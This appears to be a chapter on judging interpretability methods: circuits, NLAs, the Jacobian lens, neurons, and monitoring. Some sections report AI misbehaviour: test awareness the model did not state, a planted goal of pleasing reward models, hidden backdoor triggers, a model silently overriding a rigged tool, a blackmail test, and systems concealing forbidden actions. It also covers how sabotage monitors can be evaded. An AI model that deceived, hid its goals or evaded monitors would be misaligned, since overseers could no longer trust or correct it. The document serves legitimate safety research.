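Circuit researchers want a circuit to be faithful, complete and minimal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit can't always be all three. One reason is that many small contributions can add up. Suppose a model scores 10 on a task, with 9 points from five important components and 1 point from twenty minor ones that contribute 0.05 each. A circuit of the five important components misses 10% of the score. To reduce the gap to 5%, a researcher has to add at least ten minor components. Each adds only 0.5% of the model's score, so all ten would fail the 1% minimality test that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2.

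Faithfulness and completeness can conflict when the effects of omitted components cancel out. For example, a model's main components might contribute 4 points, while some helpers add 1 and some opposing components subtract 1. The total is 4, so a circuit of the main components alone looks perfectly faithful. If a researcher adds the opposing components, the circuit's score drops to 3. The circuit then contains more of the real mechanism but looks less faithful until someone also finds the helpers. Something similar may have happened in GPT-2, where the fuller circuit had a larger faithfulness gap than the simpler one.

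The circuit's purpose can often settle the conflict. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs completeness, because a backup component that the circuit leaves out could restore the behaviour. A teacher who wants to show students the main steps can use a smaller circuit and say how much it misses. If the purpose is still open, researchers can publish the frontier by releasing circuits of several sizes with all three scores for each. They should also recognise that a better circuit may exist, because finding the best one takes so much computation that existing algorithms only approximate it.

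### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

All of these comparisons rely on numbers, and a number can be precise without measuring what researchers care about. Olah and Jermyn report that their team tried tanh regularisation in its work on SAEs. This method penalises active entries using a function that levels off for large values. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the team realised they were misleading only after examining the features themselves.

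Olah and Jermyn think this risk is greatest in young sciences. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spreads and correlation but look very different when plotted. Researchers in a young field, unlike those in a mature one, don't yet know which statistics to trust or which few hypotheses to compare, and the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing explanations of the sun's energy could have tested them very well without considering nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn therefore want researchers to treat detailed qualitative observations as evidence in their own right and to develop measurements from them, just as biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells.

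They also suggest that summary statistics are popular partly because they are easy to defend to others. A chart with error bars looks scientific even if nobody has shown that what it measures matters.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes nearly the opposite demand, comparing a claim without an estimate of uncertainty to a clinical trial without a confidence interval. It points to psychology, where many published findings turned out to be false positives. Psychologists responded with reforms such as preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, making it harder to try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked.

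The two positions are closer than they first appear. Olah and Jermyn admit that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A project could satisfy both positions if researchers explore freely, write down a prediction and then test it on new data.

Researchers still disagree about whether a striking observation can be enough without a formal test. It can be for a pattern in the weights themselves, such as the one connecting curve detectors, but most results from SAEs need both observation and a formal test, because each catches errors that the other misses. A preregistered test of tanh regularisation would have confirmed the improvement in the summary statistics and missed the problem, which was what those statistics measured. Looking at features would not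 have revealed the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because features from random networks also looked meaningful. It makes sense to read a random sample of the raw results first, to see whether the measure tracks the property of interest, and then run the statistical test.

### How long to support a promising method

A method may be less accurate than its rivals today but seem likely to lead to more discoveries. Researchers then have to decide how long to wait for its accuracy to improve, and AI laboratories will not wait as long as astronomers did for the Copernican system to become more accurate than Ptolemy's.

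Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, examine a long-running dispute of this kind. Some researchers favor the intrinsic approach of building models designed to be explained, while others favor the post-hoc approach of explaining ordinary models after training, as most methods in this field do. Madsen and colleagues argue that neither approach has been fruitful, because each has produced few explanations that proved faithful, and they call for new approaches. They compare the dispute to the seventeenth-century argument over whether light is a particle or a wave, where both sides were partly right.

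They also explain why comparing present performance can be unfair. Most AI research aims only at better predictions, so researchers who build explainable models are always catching up with systems that have had far more investment. This is a reasonable argument for patience, but supporters of any neglected method could make it, even one that will never work.

A method's rate of improvement is more informative than its current accuracy. If a method is right 60% of the time and gains five points a year, while its rival is right 85% of the time and gains one, the newer method will catch up in a little over six years. Such forecasts are unreliable because progress often slows. They are also worthless if the metric doesn't track how useful the method is. For example, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became steadily better at reconstruction but improved little on practical tasks.

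It is therefore better to ask a method's supporters which obstacles remain and then check whether researchers overcome them. Gross and colleagues named two for compact proofs. They had not tried models with the small feedforward networks found in ordinary transformers, and worst-case errors grew too quickly as they combined parts of a model. Researchers made progress on the first within months, but two years later the second still prevents useful guarantees for whole models. This record justifies having some researchers continue to work on compact proofs, but a developer could not rely on such proofs to approve a language model.

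Supporting a method is also less risky than depending on it. If ten researchers spend two years on an idea that fails, the field loses twenty person-years of work but learns something about why it failed. A developer who trusts the same idea too early may release a dangerous model. Madsen and colleagues similarly suggest that intrinsic explanations suit critical applications, while post-hoc ones can suit drug discovery, where scientists will check each hypothesis in the laboratory.

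### A worked choice between two methods

Prospector and Sentry are two invented methods with different strengths. Prospector searches a model's activations without labels and proposes explanations of what it finds. In tests on many models, 20 of its 50 proposals held up in follow-up experiments, and repeated runs gave somewhat different lists of proposals. Sentry detects one behaviour, deliberate sabotage of computer code. It caught 95 of 100 planted cases and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless cases. Three independent teams got similar results, but they tested it on only one family of models.

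A research group scores both methods from 0 to 10 on each criterion. It then sets two groups of weights, one for exploring a new model and one for deciding whether a model is safe to release:

| Criterion | Prospector | Sentry | Weight for exploration | Weight for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 9 | 20% | 40% |
| Consistency | 5 | 7 | 5% | 10% |
| Scope | 8 | 3 | 20% | 10% |
| Simplicity | 5 | 8 | 10% | 5% |
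| Fruitfulness | 9 | 3 | 40% | 5% |
| Objectivity | 4 | 8 | 5% | 30% |
| **Total for exploration** | **6.95** | **5.15** | | |
| **Total for safety** | **4.80** | **7.55** | | |

Each total is the weighted sum of a method's scores. Prospector has the higher total for exploration and Sentry has the higher total for safety, although each method's scores are the same in both cases. The weights differ because mistakes have different consequences. During exploration, a wrong proposal wastes perhaps a day of follow-up work, and 20 correct discoveries easily justify 30 wasted days. In a release decision, a wrong "safe" verdict could harm many people, and nobody may notice the mistake in time.

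The weights are a matter of judgement, so the group should check whether reasonable changes would reverse the result. For exploration, Sentry would outrank Prospector if the group moved more than about 16 percentage points of weight from fruitfulness to accuracy. The safety ranking is more secure, because the group would have to move 25 points from accuracy to fruitfulness before Prospector tied with Sentry.

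The group should also choose the weights before it sees the scores, or it could adjust them until its favourite wins. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers conducting real evaluations define success before applying a method and report the results on every dimension, including the unfavourable ones. They admit that the thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis and that a method can do well on one task, such as recalling facts, but badly on another, such as reasoning.

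Adding up scores has a more serious weakness for safety decisions, because a high score on one criterion can offset a failure on another. Even if Sentry scored zero for scope, its safety total would fall only from 7.55 to 7.25. Yet catching 95 cases in 100 is weak evidence of how well it would work on a model from a different family. For a release decision, the group should first set minimum requirements, such as successful tests on the same kind of model, and use the totals only to compare methods that meet them. If the new model belongs to an untested family, Sentry fails this requirement despite its higher total, and the group has to test Sentry on that family before relying on it.

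## Deciding what a method may be used for, with three cases

After testing a method, a laboratory still has to decide how much to rely on it for each job, because it can be good enough for one and far too unreliable for another. Three methods that attracted attention in 2026 show how researchers make this decision. One describes activations in ordinary sentences, one lists the words a model is inclined to produce, and one returns to reading single neurons.

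### Four degrees of adoption

A laboratory can let a method suggest hypotheses, treat its output as evidence that other methods must confirm, run it as a monitor on working systems, or make it the main safeguard against some kind of harm. Mistakes become more expensive at each step:

| Role | Cost of a mistake | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Hours or days of follow-up work | Some correct suggestions that people would have missed, and a way to check them |
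| Supplying evidence | A wrong explanation | Known error rates, and other methods that do not share its errors |
| Monitoring | Missed incidents and wasted reviews | Few false alarms on real traffic, at a cost the developer can afford |
| Main safeguard | Harm that nothing else stops | Very few misses, even when a person or the model tries to evade it |

The second role requires known error rates. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model recognised a test. Their method detects recognition in 60% of the cases where it occurred and falsely detects it in 10% of the cases where it did not. A positive result raises the chance to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. A positive result from a second method with the same error rates raises it to 80%, but only if the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods tend to err for the same reason, the second result adds little.

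Confirmation usually requires an intervention, because two features with similar descriptions can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic, describe two features that were both active on the word "green". When they asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature concerned the numerical colour codes that programmers use. The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature. Information about which later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381.

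Monitors have a different difficulty because nearly everything they examine is harmless. Sentry, the invented sabotage detector from the previous section, caught 95% of sabotage and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless code. If 100 out of a million pieces of code contain sabotage, Sentry catches 95 of them and raises 19,998 false alarms, so about one alert in 210 is real. A developer can accept this if an inexpensive second check sorts the alerts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

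Sentry would be a much weaker main safeguard than its 95% suggests. Someone who can try 20 different kinds of sabotage, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. So before relying on a safeguard, a developer needs tests in which people try to defeat it.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented the method at Anthropic in May. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

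1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs its own version of the activation, ĥ.
3. The training program calculates the error, ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. The reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which means that it writes several descriptions and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

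The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training started. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this step also introduces unknown biases, since the verbaliser first learns to describe activations from another model's guesses about them.

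### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee true text

Training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, even if the text is false or unreadable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the final NLAs wrote their descriptions in a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

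The ordinary meaning of an NLA's explanation can still be false. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Such a mistake can help reconstruction, because a false detail about the right subject still leads the reconstructor towards roughly the right activation. The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

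Training made the descriptions more informative on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so a higher FVE doesn't mean that an NLA makes fewer mistakes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and for claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, both of which were more often correct. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read. Auditors care most about what the model was thinking, and nobody can check claims about that by rereading the text.

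### How the researchers confirmed what the NLAs suggested

The best-confirmed finding came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the training data. These examples are strong confirmation because they existed whether or not the NLA had read the activations correctly.

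In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used that answer instead of the tool's. To check this, the researchers traced how the model's features affected its answer and found that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". Tracing also relies on activations, so it is a less independent check than the training data was, but it would be unlikely to produce the same error by chance.

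The researchers also edited the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the NLA's text, along with related words, and ran the original and edited text through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" after this change, but the method succeeded only about half the time and some endings were incoherent.

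A similar edit, from "reward" to "penalty", made the model more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for, even though its instructions rewarded even numbers. A random vector had less effect. This result is more convincing than the rhyme, because the model did not go on to write the edited words. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

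### NLAs in safety audits

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it otherwise would and may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion by generating descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

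Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect its belief. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the NLA's figure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same. This supports using the figure to compare evaluations, but it is not an estimate of how strongly the model suspected a test, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would also have raised it.

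The researchers also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the 2025 auditing game's model, which had a planted goal of pleasing reward models. Agents with an NLA could identify this goal without access to the model's training data, which the researchers had not seen agents do reliably with earlier tools. NLAs also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs did not help in either case.

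NLAs gave no benefit to agents that could search only the pretraining data. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the incriminating documents almost immediately. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual odd behaviours that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models, and an investigator of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

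The compute NLAs require limits their other uses. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. On this evidence, NLAs are suitable for the first role, and their output can serve as evidence when another method confirms it.

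### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens requires far fewer resources to use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues developed it at Anthropic to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have said (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). It improves on the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it stored information in the same format.

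The new lens first estimates how a small change in the middle layer would affect the last one. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that records such effects. If raising one number in the middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the matching entry in the grid is 3. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

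Here h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. The second line rescales the result (norm), converts it into a score for each token (W_U) and turns the scores into probabilities (softmax). A person then reads the most probable tokens.

Averaging over prompts is essential because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to express a concept with how it uses that concept there. The average keeps mostly the general part. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the formula would give the logit lens.

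In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but as the model counted, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional" when the model had not written that it suspected a test. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these readings come from a small "workspace" of concepts that the model can report and use in reasoning.

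### How other researchers tested the lens

Anthropic asked for a public review of its global workspace paper and shared a draft in advance, so the reviewer and two students could repeat several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the most persuasive evidence came from interventions. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model presumably identifies France first. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the intermediate concept in the model's activations with another, which changed the final answer.

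In the middle layers, replacing "France" worked much better than replacing "Paris" directly, which suggests that the model used the country as a step. If replacing "France" worked only because the two have similar directions, so that changing one partly changes the other, then replacing "Paris" directly should have worked at least as well. The evidence was less clear in Qwen, where the two replacements worked about equally well on some prompts.

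The reviewer concluded that the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. It can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the averaging is crude, so the reviewer expected it to miss some concepts and report others that were not there. In one example that impressed the reviewer, the model had apparently recognised a set of search results as a prompt injection, meaning text planted to hijack it. The reviewer had not thought of that explanation on first reading the case.

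A commenter on the review ran a test, planned in advance, on a model known to sometimes follow a hint without saying so. A detector built from the lens scored 0.746 on new examples, against 0.690 for a method based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand, so the lens did not pass. On control inputs without hints, the detector scored 0.591. The commenter described this as chance, but the uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659 did not include 0.5.

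*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Its author, a self-described beginner working on an ordinary Mac, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small GPT-2 models. The logit lens predicted the model's next token better in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one. It also better predicted tokens further ahead, which the Jacobian lens ought to do well.

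The author had checked the code carefully. Setting J_ℓ to make no change reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The result is good evidence that the lens does not work well on small GPT-2 models, but the logit lens is known to work unusually well on those models, and the largest one tested had only 355 million parameters.

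The same experiments produced a false success. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens seemed to win in seven layers. But its top-ranked tokens were nearly all commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different tokens across 60 prompts. Common tokens are often correct, so the lens scored higher without reading anything from the model.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

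The original lens gave mostly unreadable results in roughly the first third of a model. Perhaps those layers contain no concepts that the model could put into words, or perhaps the lens fails to find them. The developers of the R-lens tested the second possibility in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026). To calculate a Jacobian for an early layer, a computer works backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens makes three changes to this backward calculation:

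- It treats the factor that rescales each activation as fixed.
- It treats part of each neuron's nonlinear response as fixed.
- Where the model multiplies two signals, it divides the effect equally between them instead of counting it twice.

The model runs as before. At the word "Jordan" in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens listed "basketball" by layer 4, while the original lens didn't list it until layer 20.

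The developers tested whether these readings reflected information the model used. They took 30 questions that require an intermediate step, removed the direction for that step and measured how much accuracy fell. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell more when they removed the R-lens direction than when they removed the original lens's direction. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, and its advantage was greatest on the biggest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

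The R-lens results suggest that the absence of coherent content in early layers, which Gurnee and colleagues had described as part of the workspace's structure, was partly an artefact of the original lens. The results therefore affect a claim about the model as well as the assessment of the tool.

By October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) had combined the R-lens with another improvement. The original average weights every position in the text equally, although some give very noisy results. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The lens also removes tokens that appear for spurious reasons. In the researchers' tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

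Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes as preliminary. Filtering also calls for some caution because it can hide signs that the lens is inaccurate, leaving a list of words that looks as sensible as one from an accurate lens. Interventions like those in the R-lens study can help show whether the lens is accurate.

### What released code made possible

Unlike Galileo, who told other astronomers little about his lenses, Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens. Neuronpedia also hosted ready-made lenses for open models that anyone could try, and the commenter who ran the planned test used one of them. The GPT-2 author rewrote the method to run on an old computer and checked the new version against Anthropic's code.

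Other people released lenses too. *jspace-lenses* (2026) has lenses for two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* (2026) contains original lenses and R-lenses fitted with the same recipe on the same prompts, so anyone comparing the two kinds can be fairly sure that a difference comes from the backward calculation.

It also helped that fitting a lens takes little work or compute. The reviewer found that a coding agent could reproduce the lens reasonably well from the paper, and in Anthropic's own tests, 10 prompts worked almost as well as 1,000. Fitting a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four prompts, took about an hour on eight processors. Anthropic also released training code and NLAs for open models, but changing how an NLA learns means repeating a training process that takes much more compute.

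Outsiders could test the lens on Qwen or GPT-2, but they still could not repeat the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they did not have its weights. The J++ lens came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so it is weaker evidence of independent interest than the R-lens.

### The return to single neurons

A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that the small network in each layer computes. Researchers began with neurons because they could read them directly, then largely gave them up because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, raters gave the typical neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Superposition seemed to explain such results, so researchers turned to SAEs.

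In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write *Zoom In*, which had argued for superposition using an example from the image classifier InceptionV1. A car detector in that network appeared to spread its information across unrelated dog detectors, and *Zoom In* suggested that later neurons might recombine it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

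In his main experiment, he rebuilt InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements, without changing its size or training data. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the improved version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under the superposition account, one would expect them to respond to more mixtures of unrelated concepts.

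Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction (strongly positive or strongly negative), 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's original job grows. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

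In a companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in another Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters. They found that:

- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell whether a passage would activate it with 95% accuracy, when the alternatives were random passages.
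- Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that a simulation could repair.

AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments. They could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is the most impressive result, because a description that only summarised existing examples would be a poor guide to writing stronger ones.

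### How neurons compare with trained methods

Neurons are clearly more objective units than SAE features. Two SAEs trained from different seeds can share less than half their features, but everyone who studies the same model finds the same neurons. Researchers who study neurons also don't have to train an SAE or deal with its reconstruction error. They can still disagree about what a neuron does, and Cammarata notes that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as a single job.

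Random passages make an easy comparison, so the 95% figure does not show that neurons are easier to predict than SAE features. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any method can tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A harder test would use passages about Utah and Wyoming. Heap and colleagues found that features from networks with random weights could also receive accurate descriptions, so a fair comparison would give the same test to neurons, SAE features and features from random networks.

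Comparisons on practical tasks have had mixed results. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, individual numbers in a layer's activation isolated one variable better than SAE features did, but not as well as directions learned for the task. Those numbers belong to the list that all layers share, so they are not neurons in Goodfire's sense. Even if every neuron has one clear function, that shared list can still represent more concepts than it has numbers. The Jacobian lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, far more than the number of entries in an activation.

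A defender of SAEs could also object that Tigges and colleagues removed weak activations. The average loss was 2.9%, but the loss on one rare behaviour may be much larger, just as two SAEs with similar overall scores differed greatly in how well they captured refusal. Another objection comes from the Atari chip. Its engineers knew what every transistor did, but a list of transistors would not have explained how the processor ran a program. Tigges and colleagues partly answer this by tracing how neurons affect one another in circuits, rather than only labelling them one at a time.

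Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are readable. Cammarata also co-wrote the companion paper, so neither publication independently supports the other. He presents his essay as a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has published collections of neurons that other researchers can browse. The evidence is good enough to justify studying neurons again and using them to suggest hypotheses. Researchers outside Goodfire should repeat the comparisons with harder examples before anyone abandons trained methods.

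### Social reasons for adopting a method

Cammarata writes that a few well-known examples convinced much of the field, himself included, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The dog-and-car circuit was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In*, and the only one he ever saw. His recollection is one participant's view, and researchers had other reasons to adopt SAEs, including neurons' poor scores in 2023. But a memorable example is easy to repeat, and later researchers may build on it without checking it.

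Readers' expectations also influence what researchers report. Cammarata did not think a single score for how clean a network is was important, so he removed it from his draft. Early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number, and he put one back. This fits Olah and Jermyn's suspicion that summary statistics are popular partly because they are easy to defend to others.

Anthropic's reputation and contacts helped bring attention to the Jacobian lens. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory of the brain that the workspace idea is based on. Inviting critics is good practice by Longino's standards, but the company chose whom to ask. The GPT-2 result is a useful complement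 because Anthropic did not choose its author.

Convenience is a more defensible reason to adopt a method, at least for suggesting hypotheses. The reviewer thought SAEs probably capture more of the important concepts, but the Jacobian lens is easier to use and has fewer settings to choose. If a tool takes an hour to set up, people can try it on many problems and quickly find out where it fails. But ease of use isn't evidence that the readings are correct, and a tool can gain many users before anyone measures how often it is wrong.

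### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier.

One reason is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

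Lindsey argues that if a model's written reasoning reveals less, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect the model's activations directly. A method used this way would have reached the third degree of adoption.

Published results on NLAs show some of the obstacles. NLAs produce false statements, so someone has to check their alerts, and they take too much compute to run on every token. A monitor that runs on only a sample of tokens can miss signs of deception. If those signs appear on 1% of a response's tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including one. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected the model's awareness of the test less often than the model's written reasoning revealed it, because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

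A larger sample would not help if the verbaliser cannot describe what it receives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a secret trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. A simple probe could be better at detecting that kind of fault, so a developer has reason to run one alongside the verbaliser.
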